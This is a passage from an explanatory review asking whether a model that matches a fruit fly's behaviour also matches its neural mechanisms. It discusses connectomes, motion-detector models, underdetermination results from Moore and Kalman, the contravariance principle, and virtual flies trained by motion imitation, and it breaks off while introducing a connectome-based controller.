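# Does matching an organism's behaviour imply matching its internal mechanisms?

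## Behaviour, mechanism and the fruit fly as a test case

Computer models can now reproduce a good deal of animal behaviour. Some simulated flies walk and fly much as real ones do, and some networks respond to moving images roughly as a fly's eye and brain would. Concluding that such a model also works like the animal requires an inference from its movements or choices to its mechanism, meaning its internal parts and how they act on one another. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is unusually good for checking this inference because researchers have mapped its wiring and can record from chosen neurons or switch them off.

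Companies and hobbyists also publicly infer matching mechanisms from behaviour. Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology company, claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain, and its video showed that brain steering a simulated body through a virtual world. *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, quotes a warning about such work from the biologist Bing Wen Brunton, whose team had just used a worm's wiring to drive a fly's body. In September 2026, after the release of a new map of the fly's nervous system, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing the virtual-reality game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations with available code. Most did not contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator said that the system was overtrained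 on a single track and did not generalise to others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other projects had trained a very flexible controller on top of the wiring, and Mineault concluded that in those "the connectome is beside the point".

Matching behaviour does not by itself imply a matching mechanism. Two nervous systems that work in the same way, in the same body and surroundings, will behave in the same way, but different mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour. Matching behaviour can still be evidence of a matching mechanism, though the evidence is weaker the more alternative mechanisms would have produced that behaviour. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where the data fit several mechanisms equally well.

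### Behavioural, algorithmic and component match

Two pocket calculators can add 27 and 15 by different methods. One adds in columns. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, keeps the 2, carries the 1, and adds 2, 1 and 1 to get 4. The other starts at 27 and counts up by one, fifteen times. Both show 42, and both will get any other sum right. This is a behavioural match, which means that two systems give the same outputs for the inputs on which someone has compared them. They may still differ on measures that nobody has checked. Someone who also timed the calculators might notice that the counting one slows down as the second number grows, and the two would then not match on speed.

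Two systems match algorithmically when they also compute the same intermediate quantities in the same causal order. To add 27 and 15, the counting calculator passes through 28, 29 and 30, which the column calculator never computes. This difference shows up in their answers when the calculators are damaged. If its carry is disabled, the column calculator gives 32 for 27 + 15 but still correctly gives 36 for 21 + 15. If the counting calculator skips one step in each sum, both answers are one too low.

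A component match means that a named part of the model responds and acts as its counterpart does in the animal. It can hold for one part and fail for the rest. The two calculators might contain the same keypad chip, but we couldn't tell from this how either one adds. An algorithmic match also doesn't guarantee a component match. A laptop program can add in columns, with the same carries in the same order, on a processor that has no part reserved for carrying.

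These distinctions are close to the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical material that carries out those steps. A behavioural match bears on the computational level, though only for the inputs tested, and an algorithmic match bears on the algorithmic level. A component match covers only part of the implementational level, because it depends on what a part does and not on what it is made of, so a simulated neuron with no cell membrane can count as a match.

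### Why the fly is a good test

To compare a model's internal mechanisms with an animal's, researchers need to know what is inside the animal. For the fly they have a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and how many synapses (contact points) each connection has. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin sections and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct the tracing. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, from a female. The map, called FlyWire after the consortium that made it, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, and the corrections took about 33 person-years.

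FlyWire maps a fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. The nerve cord controls the legs and wings, so a brain map alone cannot show the whole route from eye to leg. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports 125 million synaptic connections and describes the map as the largest of any brain to date by number of neurons.

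Neither map includes every synapse. In the male map, only 40.1% of the synaptic connections that the software detected have a corrected neuron at both ends. Most of the missing ones are on fine twigs that the tracing left disconnected from their neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues judge that FlyWire includes nearly all connections between neurons that have more than nine synapses, but misses some weaker ones.

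The fly's second advantage is that its neurons come in types that recur from one animal to the next. Berg and colleagues sorted the male's neurons into 11,691 types by shape and connections, and found a counterpart in earlier maps for 97.5% of the neurons. Male and female brains are also largely alike, with 7,205 types that look the same in both and 445 that either differ or occur in only one. This regularity makes a component match testable, because if a model contains a unit labelled with a cell type, every normal fly of the right sex has the cells to compare it with. However, Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that the main neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for smell and memory, vary a good deal between flies.

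The third advantage is that fly researchers can switch on a foreign gene in a chosen cell type, using a genetic method called split-GAL4. GAL4 is a protein that switches on any gene placed behind a matching stretch of DNA. The method divides GAL4 into two halves that work only together, and puts each half under the control of a different piece of fly DNA. The foreign gene then switches on only in cells where both pieces are active. That gene may make the cell glow when the cell is active, so that a microscope can record its activity, or it may let an experimenter excite the cell or shut it down. Meissner, Vannan and colleagues (2025), in *A split-GAL4 driver line resource for Drosophila neuron types*, tried more than 77,000 pairings of half-drivers and released 3,060 breeding lines for the adult nervous system. They rated 1,767 of these as top quality, with strong labelling of a single cell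 type and little elsewhere. Search tools link pictures of the lines to the neurons in the connectomes.

A researcher can therefore compare a unit in a model with the corresponding cell type in a living fly. They can compare tuning, meaning the stimuli to which each responds most, such as edges moving upwards. They can also switch off the cell type in the fly and the unit in the model, and see whether the behaviour changes in the same way.

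### What a connectome contains and omits

Before anyone had a fly connectome, neuroscientists already disagreed about how far a brain's wiring explains its function. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 public debate in which Sebastian Seung, later a leader of FlyWire, argued that wiring maps could reveal the brain's computations. J. Anthony Movshon of New York University replied that one could know every connection and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into behaviour.

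A simple equation for one neuron in a simulation shows what the two were arguing about. Models differ in detail, but many use something close to this:

τᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Eᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ · sⱼ · Nᵢⱼ · r(Vⱼ) + inputᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, and the sum runs over all neurons j that send signals to it. Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them, and r is a rule that turns the sender's voltage into an outgoing signal. The connectome gives N directly, and s can be inferred from it. It does not give the physiological parameters: the effect of a single synapse (gᵢⱼ), the time constant that governs how fast the neuron reacts and recovers (τᵢ), and the resting level, which helps determine how excitable the neuron is (Eᵢ).

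FlyWire has 2,700,513 connections of five or more synapses among 134,181 neurons. A simulation with a separate strength for each connection would need 2.7 million values of g, plus about 268,000 values of τ and E, and the map contains none of these values. To reduce the number, some modellers assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its synapse count, with the same factor throughout the brain. Others allow a different factor for each pair of cell types. A single factor is wrong in places, because Dorkenwald and colleagues cite evidence that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

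Whether a connection excites or inhibits is also inferred. Software predicts from the microscope images which transmitter a neuron releases, and modellers then usually treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. The predictions are good in aggregate, but some are wrong, and Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, add that the same transmitter can excite or inhibit depending on the receiving neuron's receptor, as glutamate does in flies. One mistake can matter a good deal. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a third map, of a female's brain and nerve cord, as a network of simulated neurons without training it. The map contains two APL neurons, which in a living fly release GABA and keep activity in the mushroom body sparse. The software had labelled them as acetylcholine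 neurons, so in the simulation they excited the cells they should have inhibited.

Electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one neuron to another, are almost entirely missing from the fly maps because the microscope images are not sharp enough to show them reliably. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told The Transmitter that anyone working from the chemical synapses alone would miss "a lot of parallel pathways". Minnick and colleagues found a clear example in the fly's fastest escape jump, which starts with a spike in a large neuron called the giant fibre. The giant fibre drives a motor neuron for the jump. In the map, this motor neuron gets only 13 chemical synapses from the giant fibre, 0.5% of its input, and in the simulation the signal stopped there. In a living fly the two cells are also coupled electrically. The motor neuron began to respond after the researchers added a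 connection by hand, equivalent to about 104 synapses on each side. They knew what to add because physiologists had previously recorded from the cells.

A connectome also records the wiring at only one moment. It does not show how experience alters synapses or how neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, change the way neurons respond. Kyllmann and Keesey stress that the same wiring can support different computations depending on an animal's state. A model with perfect wiring could therefore still have the mechanism wrong.

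### Two ways to build a model fly

One way to model an animal starts from its behaviour. In behaviour cloning, a model learns from examples to output the action that a demonstrator took in the same situation. Motion imitation uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts to raise it. The score depends on how closely a simulated body follows recorded movements. The Transmitter describes a simulated whole-body fly of broadly this kind, from Srinivas Turaga's group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, that learned to walk and fly under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network. Such training uses no information about the animal's neurons, and the network's units have no designated counterparts among its cells. A component match is therefore undefined until a researcher finds a way to pair units with cells.

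The other way starts from the wiring. A connectome-constrained model takes its connections from a connectome, and its builders assume or train the physiological parameters. It is normally a recurrent network, one whose connections form loops, so a unit's activity can affect that same unit later. Each unit stands for a particular neuron or cell type, so researchers can check it against recordings. To produce behaviour from the simulated activity, many of these models need a decoder, a second trained network whose output researchers score. A powerful decoder can do much of the computation itself, which is close to Mineault's complaint about the videos.

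Researchers commonly take two precautions with models of this sort. One is to train an ensemble, a set of models with the same constraints and task but separate training runs. Flyvis, for example, is an ensemble of fifty models of the fly's visual system. If the models all perform well but differ internally, the wiring and the task together have not determined the mechanism. The other precaution is to build a rewired control, a copy of the model with shuffled connections, to test whether the real wiring matters. Minnick and colleagues shuffled each neuron's partners while keeping its number of connections and their signs. Stimulating a class of visual neurons that detect looming objects made the giant fibre fire at 44.7 spikes a second in the original network, but not at all in the shuffled copy.

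Some models fall between the two approaches. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) presents a controller that has the layout of the fly's connectome but is trained by reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. When a model like this walks well, the wiring or the training may be responsible, and observing the walking is not enough to tell which.

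## Why different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour

The two pocket calculators illustrate a general result about machines whose internal workings are hidden. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore studied devices with a finite number of internal states. At each step, a device receives an input, moves to a state that depends on that input and its previous state, and gives an output that depends on the new state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but cannot observe the states.

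Suppose two boxes each have a button and a light, and each press switches the light between on and off. The first box contains a device with two states, one for an even number of presses and one for an odd number. The second contains a device that counts presses in a cycle of four (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and has the light on only at 1 and 3. The lights will match after any number of presses, but the second device is in different states after two presses and after four, while the first is in the same state.

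Moore showed that if the right inputs can take such a machine from any state to any other, then exactly one of the machines that no experiment can distinguish from it has the fewest states, ignoring differences in the states' names. For the light, this is the two-state device. Behaviour therefore determines the smallest machine that could be in the box, but the actual machine may be larger.

Real experiments also end, and Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a further test. A third box, for example, might work normally for a thousand presses and then stick. Knowing a limit on the machine's number of states removes this problem. If two machines with at most n states each start in known states and agree on every input sequence of 2n − 1 steps, they will always agree. For animals, no known limit is small enough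 to be useful.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme mechanism to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He was thinking of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He rejected the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.

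In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

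Such a machine would be enormous. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Someone could amend the claim so that a machine counts as intelligent only if the resources it needs do not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that anyone who makes this amendment accepts his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

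A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whichever side is right about what intelligence requires, matching behaviour does not imply matching mechanisms, because looking up a stored answer and working one out are different processes.

Size matters much more when the question is about a real animal. A fruit fly's eye has roughly 750 facets. Even if each facet could register only light or dark, there would be 2⁷⁵⁰ possible views at a single instant, or about 10²²⁶. A fly can't steer by looking up whole scenes in a table, because the table wouldn't fit inside it. In practice, the only alternatives that matter are mechanisms small enough to fit.

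### Two ways to detect motion

Research on motion vision provides two small mechanisms of this kind. A single receptor in the eye registers the brightness of one patch of the scene, which is not enough to determine the direction of motion. To detect direction, a circuit has to delay the signal from one receptor and compare it with the signal from a neighbouring one. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed one such circuit in 1956 to explain how beetles turn to follow a moving pattern. Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed another in 1965 after recording from cells in the rabbit's retina.

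*A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes two models of a motion detector, Hassenstein and Reichardt's and Barlow and Levick's. In both, the detector responds most to motion in its preferred direction, and the opposite direction is called the null direction. Hassenstein and Reichardt put a delay on the side that something moving in the preferred direction reaches first, and the delayed signal strengthens the response. Barlow and Levick put the delay on the other side, and the delayed signal suppresses the response.

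A simplified version of each detector fits on one line. Let A and B be neighbouring receptors, each equal to 1 in any time step when a spot lights it and 0 otherwise. Both detectors respond more strongly to movement from A to B than from B to A.

Detector 1 (Hassenstein and Reichardt): A(t−1) × B(t)

Detector 2 (Barlow and Levick): A(t) × (1 − B(t−1))

Suppose that the spot lights A at step 1 and B at step 2. Detector 1 gives 0 at step 1, because A was not lit earlier, and 1 at step 2, because A was lit one step before B. Detector 2 gives 1 at step 1, because A is lit and B was not lit before it, and 0 at step 2, because A is dark. Each detector's total is 1. If the spot moves from B to A instead, detector 1 gives 0 at both steps because B is not lit after A. Detector 2 gives 0 at step 1, because A is dark, and 0 at step 2, because the earlier signal from B blocks its response to A. Each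 detector's total is then 0.

The two detectors therefore match perfectly on a spot that moves one receptor per step, provided that the experimenter looks only at totals. Other stimuli separate them:

| Stimulus | Total from detector 1 | Total from detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0 | 1 |
| A, a dark step, then B | 0 | 1 |
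| B, a dark step, then A | 0 | 1 |

The simplest way to tell the detectors apart is a single flash at A. Detector 2 responds because B was not lit just before, while detector 1 stays silent because it needs input at both points. The last two rows show that a slower spot would also distinguish them, because detector 1 then misses the movement in both directions and detector 2 responds to both. Measuring response times would work too, since detector 2 responds to the original moving spot one step earlier than detector 1.

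These differences can disappear further along the pathway. In the fly, large neurons called tangential cells receive excitation from motion detectors that prefer one direction and, through intermediate cells, inhibition from detectors that prefer the opposite one. They in effect subtract one signal from the other. To do the same here, give each detector a mirror image with A and B swapped, and subtract the mirror's total from the original's. With Σ for a sum over all the steps of a trial, the results are:

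Detector 1: ΣA(t−1)B(t) − ΣB(t−1)A(t)

Detector 2: ΣA(t−1)B(t) − ΣB(t−1)A(t) + ΣA(t) − ΣB(t)

The totals differ only in the last pair of terms, which equals the number of steps A was lit minus the number B was lit. This is zero for any stimulus that lights both receptors for equally long. The two detectors therefore now give identical totals for the slow spots and the simultaneous flashes, which the original detectors responded to differently, but a flash at A alone still gives 0 for one and 1 for the other. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* describes these two detectors and three other standard models as "partially equivalent".

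*Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (Haag, Arenz and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar effect in more realistic simulations of the fly's T4 cells, the first neurons to signal direction in the pathway for brightening light. One model enhanced the response to the preferred direction, a second suppressed the response to the null direction, and a third did both. Model T4 cells with only one mechanism responded almost as strongly to null motion as to preferred motion, while those with both hardly responded to null motion. After the subtraction in the model tangential cells, the three versions responded much alike. If a behaviour depends on the subtracted signal, it is hard to infer from the behaviour which mechanisms the T4 cells use.

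Haag and colleagues also recorded from T4 cells in living flies. They used a telescope to light single points of the fly's visual grid, first in isolation and then in sequence, and compared the response to each sequence with the sum of the responses to its separate flashes. Enhancement makes the response to the preferred sequence larger than that sum, and suppression makes the response to the null sequence smaller. T4 cells that prefer upward motion showed both, with enhancement in the lower part of each cell's receptive field and suppression in the upper part, so neither classic detector alone explains their responses.

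The choice of stimulus nearly hid one of the mechanisms, suppression. Haag and colleagues saw clear enhancement but no significant suppression when they used horizontal bars 180 degrees wide. A single wide bar produced almost no response in a T4 cell, so there was almost nothing to suppress. Bars only 4.5 degrees wide produced strong responses and revealed the suppression. An experimenter who used only the wide bars could easily have concluded that T4 cells work as Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed.

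### The same output from differently arranged units

Networks with more units have another kind of freedom, because they can divide up the same computation in different ways. For linear systems, mathematicians know exactly how much freedom there is. A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. A network of this kind obeys two equations, in which A, B and C are now tables of numbers (matrices) and not receptors:

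x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here u is the input, x lists the activity of every unit, and y is the output. A contains the connections between units, B describes how the input reaches them, and C describes how they drive the output. Any invertible matrix T defines new units z = Tx, each a mixture of the old ones. The new system's matrices are TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹.

If both systems start at rest, the new one gives the same outputs as the original. A single pulse of input makes the original system give CB, then CAB, then CA²B, and so on. The new system's second output is CT⁻¹ × TAT⁻¹ × TB. Each T⁻¹ cancels the T beside it, which leaves CAB, and the same happens at every step. Since any input to a linear system is a series of pulses, the two systems can't be told apart by their outputs, whatever the input.

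For example, suppose the first system has two unconnected units. Both receive the input, and the output is the sum of their activity. At each step, unit 1 keeps half of its activity and unit 2 keeps nine tenths. A pulse of size 1 then produces the outputs 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. To build the second system, replace the old units with two new ones, the first equal to their sum and the second to their difference. The input now reaches only the first new unit, at double strength, and the output is that unit's activity. At each step, each new unit's activity becomes 0.7 times its own previous activity minus 0.2 times the other's. The same pulse produces the same four outputs.

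A wiring map would distinguish these systems, because the units inhibit each other in one and are unconnected in the other. Silencing the second unit in each system would also distinguish them, because the first would then give 1, 0.5 and 0.25, while the second would give 2, 1.4 and 0.98.

In the 1960s, the engineer Rudolf Kalman and others showed that this mixing is the only way two minimal systems with the same input-output behaviour can differ. A system is minimal if no system with fewer units has the same input-output behaviour. In a minimal system, the input can produce every pattern of activity, and every pattern eventually affects the output. If two minimal systems give the same output for every possible input, exactly one T turns the first into the second.

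Complete knowledge of a linear system's behaviour reveals the smallest number of units it could have and the rates at which its patterns of activity grow or decay. In the example, activity decays at the same two rates in both systems, but no single unit in the second system decays at either rate. Instead, the sum of its two units' activity halves at each step, and the difference between them falls by a tenth. The systems' components do not match under any interpretation, and their algorithms match only if a quantity spread over two units counts as the same quantity as one held in a single unit.

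Both conditions are hard to meet with an animal. Nobody observes an animal's response to every possible input. A nervous system is also unlikely to be minimal for any one behaviour, because it has to produce many others. A unit that receives the input but doesn't affect the measured output could do anything without changing the match.

### Whether harder tasks force the same solution

One objection is that all these examples involve undemanding tasks. Two receptors and a moving spot allow several designs, crabs can produce much the same stomach rhythm with different synaptic strengths, and small networks can learn modular addition by different algorithms. A harder task might rule out most of the alternatives. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins developed this objection into their contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer systems can do it, and the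 more alike those systems are likely to be.

Cao and Yamins compare telling two simple shapes apart on a grey background with sorting real photographs into a thousand categories. Far more networks can do the first task than the second. Since monkeys and people recognise objects in natural scenes very well, a network that also does so is more likely to resemble their visual systems. Cao and Yamins therefore recommend studying demanding, natural tasks rather than the simplified ones neuroscientists often use to understand a task, since a simple task may have many solutions unlike the brain's.

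There is evidence for this. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews fifteen years of work in which researchers trained networks on tasks such as recognising objects or sounds, without using brain data, and then compared them with brain recordings. Across many models, those that did better at the task also tended to predict the recordings better. Within the visual models, early layers best matched early visual areas and later layers best matched later ones. However, most of these comparisons fit each recorded neuron with a weighted mixture of model units. A good fit then shows that the two systems carry similar information, but they could still differ by the kind of mixing that T performs in the linear case.

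The principle also does not imply that a hard task has few solutions, or that its solutions are alike. Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second, which implies only that the harder task cannot have more solutions. The seven stimuli in the motion table allow 2⁷ = 128 patterns of yes-or-no answers. A task that specifies only the answers for A-then-B and B-then-A leaves 32 patterns, and a task that specifies all seven answers leaves one. Many mechanisms produce that pattern, including detector 1, detector 1 with idle parts attached, and a table with seven entries. A harder task therefore reduces the number of acceptable behaviours, but reducing the number of mechanisms behind a single behaviour requires a further limit, such as one on size.

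Yamins and Nayebi set that limit by assuming that networks are minimal. Their main theorems concern networks arranged in layers, where each unit adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear rule. One such rule, the rectifier, outputs 0 for any negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged. The nonlinear rule removes much of the freedom to mix units, because each rectifier puts a kink in the response where its own sum crosses zero, and an arbitrary mixture of units would put the kinks in the wrong places.

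Yamins and Nayebi first consider two networks whose activity matches, up to mixing, in two neighbouring layers. They prove that the units the task uses in the earlier layer must then match one to one, apart from their order and scale. A rectifier unit counts as used if its summed input crosses zero during the task and its output affects the next layer. The fraction of units that match is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m, their measure of task difficulty, is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could do the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% of the units have a counterpart in the other network.

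A second theorem starts from a match in the final layer alone. If two minimal networks match there, the units in their earlier layers also match one to one, layer by layer, because an early mismatch would grow with each nonlinear step and eventually make the final outputs differ. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible networks. If brains met the theorem's conditions, it would justify many inferences from behaviour to mechanism.

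Yamins and Nayebi name two assumptions that still need testing. The first is that both the brain and the network are minimal, and the second is that learning does not steer networks towards the rare exceptions. They speculate that evolution may favour minimal brains because those use less energy. Spare or duplicate neurons would violate the first assumption.

Trained networks do not fully meet the ideal either. Yamins and Nayebi describe an experiment in which several copies of an image-recognition network started from different random connection strengths and learned the same task. Before each nonlinear step, the copies' activity nearly matched, up to mixing. After the step, it matched much less well. If the units had matched one to one with the same sign, the match would have held after the step.

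Harder tasks may also make mechanisms more similar in some ways and less similar in others. *Contravariance Theory* cites work by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained networks more similar but their connection strengths more different. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this, because networks can perform the same computation with units that are ordered or scaled differently, or with redundant units added. A model of a fly could therefore have the right dynamics and still be wrong about which cell types are connected and how strongly.

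Cao and Yamins acknowledge that evolution also limits the argument. An animal may have needed only modest skill at an easy task. Many mechanisms could then have worked, and the animal's ancestry and development could have determined which one it has. A model trained on the task would not be especially likely to arrive at the same one. Cao and Yamins add that even a simple task can tightly constrain a small network if the network is only just large enough to perform it, and they mention the fly's circuit for tracking its heading as a possible example.

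A network's design can affect the mechanism it learns as much as the task does. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) attributes many matches between trained networks and brains to a tendency of networks to learn simple solutions, which it describes as poorly understood. It also reports that, in tasks that require remembering arbitrary sequences, ordinary recurrent networks hold the items in separate slots, much as the prefrontal cortex does, while networks with an added memory store learn to track their position along a path, like the hippocampal formation. A virtual fly controlled by a general-purpose network may likewise learn to walk in a way that suits that network and not the fly's nervous system.

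## Virtual flies trained to copy recorded movement

According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, a simulated body that learns to move purely by trial and error can develop complex behaviour, but its movements may look unnatural. Researchers therefore often train models on examples, mainly by behaviour cloning or motion imitation.

### Copying actions and copying movements

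Behaviour cloning starts from a list of N situations, each paired with the action that the demonstrator took in it. If sᵢ is a situation, aᵢ is the demonstrator's action and π(sᵢ) is the model's, training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

The double bars stand for distance, so the loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of actions. If the demonstrator turned a joint with a force of 0.5 and the model uses 0.3, that example adds 0.04 to the sum. The loss doesn't measure what happens after the action.

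This causes trouble once the model acts on its own, because the list covers only situations the demonstrator encountered. Suppose the demonstrator walks in a straight line and never strays more than 2 degrees from its heading. A small steering error may leave the model 5 degrees off, where it has no examples to follow, and its next action may well increase the error.

Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a slip at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 steps, but about 368 in a run of 1,000. A model that slipped as often but recovered at once would average only one step off course in the longer run. In 2010, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the loss in performance from a clone's errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. With Geoffrey Gordon, they later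 proposed letting the clone act, noting the situations it reaches, and asking the demonstrator what to do in each. This works when the demonstrator is a computer program, but a fly can't answer such questions.

A fly is an awkward demonstrator for another reason. Video shows how its legs moved, but not the commands that its nervous system sent to the muscles, so there are no actions to copy. Motion imitation needs only the movements. The model tries out commands, a physics simulator works out how the body moves, and the model receives a reward for staying close to the recording. A typical reward for tracking joint angles is:

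r(t) = exp(−k Σⱼ (qⱼ(t) − q̂ⱼ(t))²)

Here qⱼ is the angle of joint j in the simulation, q̂ⱼ is its angle in the recording, and k sets how sharply the reward falls as the two diverge. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the poses move apart. Training maximises the total reward over a run, so a model that stumbles and falls loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. Because the model learns from situations its own actions produce, it also practises recovering from its mistakes.

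Two controllers that produce the same joint angles earn the same reward, however differently they work.

### Flybody and NeuroMechFly

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) used motion imitation to train flybody, the simulated fly from Turaga's group at Janelia. To build the body, they took female flies apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and reassembled them in software as 67 rigid segments with 102 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The physics simulator MuJoCo computes the effects of gravity and ground contact, and approximates the forces of air on the wings.

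The virtual fly has motors at its joints instead of muscles. Most of these motors take a target position as their command, which a muscle does not. Vaxenburg and colleagues therefore caution against giving the commands a biological meaning and recommend interpreting only the resulting turning forces.

The walking controller is a feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. At each step it receives 286 numbers from the simulated senses, mostly about joint positions and movements, along with a steering command for where the body should go and which way it should face. It outputs 59 numbers that control the legs, the grip of the feet, the head and the abdomen.

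The training examples came from about 64 minutes of video of female flies walking in a circular arena, cut into roughly 13,000 clips. A camera filmed the flies from above, and tracking software located 13 points on each fly in two dimensions. Vaxenburg and colleagues had to estimate the full three-dimensional pose from those points, so the leg movements that the model learned to copy were partly inferred. The model was rewarded for matching these leg movements and following the real fly's path. Training took about a billion simulated steps.

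On 3,200 new clips, half of the errors in body orientation were below 4 degrees. Like real flies, the virtual fly kept at least three feet on the ground, and more at low speeds. It also lifted its legs in much the same order as they do. To turn, it shortened its strides on the inside of the curve and lengthened them on the outside. It differed from real flies in one respect, changing the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns.

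Flight is a better test of the model because the reward depended on the body's path and orientation, not the recorded wing angles. A built-in pattern generator supplied the wingbeat of a hovering fly, and the trained network adjusted the wingbeat's frequency and added small corrections. On new flight paths, the median position error was 0.25 mm and the median orientation error was less than 5 degrees. The wings also moved much as real wings do, partly because training discouraged large departures from the built-in pattern.

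The wingbeat frequency matched less well. Real flies changed it by up to 40 beats per second during manoeuvres, while the model changed it by no more than about 10. Vaxenburg and colleagues did not make a direct quantitative comparison because the recorded flights came from a larger species, *Drosophila hydei*, with a slower wingbeat. Still, the model seems to have followed nearly the same paths with somewhat different control of its wings, which an experimenter who tracked only the body would have missed.

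Vaxenburg and colleagues write that their controllers are analogous to the ventral nerve cord in that they turn general commands into detailed motor signals, but are "not intended as exact models" of it. They do not compare the network's units with recorded neurons, and they propose adding connectome data in future work.

The walking controller is a feedforward network, which gives a constant output when its inputs are constant, so it cannot keep up a rhythm by itself. Its stepping depends on a loop through the body, in which each command moves the legs and their new position prompts the next command. Biologists think that flies walk with the help of central pattern generators, circuits that produce a rhythm even without rhythmic input. If so, flybody matches much of a fly's walking behaviour without matching the fly's algorithm.

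*NeuroMechFly v2* (Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues, 2024) presents the other main virtual fly, a simulator to which users can connect any controller. The controller can receive images from two compound eyes with 721 facets each, readings from odour sensors on the antennae and mouthparts, and the angles and ground contacts of the legs. It sends back a target angle for each joint and a signal that turns the grip of each foot on or off. To make the strides realistic, Wang-Chen and colleagues extracted single steps from video of a fly walking down a corridor and replayed them.

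One paper introduces and compares three walking controllers. The first has six coupled oscillators, one for each leg, that coordinate the legs without feedback from them. The second has no oscillators and follows rules about neighbouring legs, such as not lifting a leg while its neighbour is in the air. The third is a hybrid that uses the oscillators but makes a correcting movement when a leg overstretches or hits something.

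Wang-Chen and colleagues scored the controllers by average speed on a flat floor and on three rugged ones, with gaps, blocks or both. On the flat floor, the oscillators and the hybrid were faster than the rules. On the rugged floors, the oscillators did badly, the rules did better and the hybrid stayed fast. Rough ground therefore separated the oscillators from the hybrid, which had done about equally well on the flat floor, much as a slower spot separates the two motion detectors. However, the score measured speed, not resemblance to a fly, so the hybrid's success doesn't show that flies use a hybrid.

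For harder tasks, Wang-Chen and colleagues kept the hybrid controller and steered it with two numbers. These set the size and direction of the oscillations on the left and right sides of the body, and so control the virtual fly's speed and turning. Any system that supplies suitable values for the two numbers can make this body walk convincingly.

### A controller with the fly's wiring

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* presents FlyGM, a controller built on the FlyWire connectome. FlyGM first learned to walk by behaviour cloning from flybody's trained controller. The team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran flybody's controller, recorded its inputs and outputs, and kept only the successful runs of more than 100 steps.

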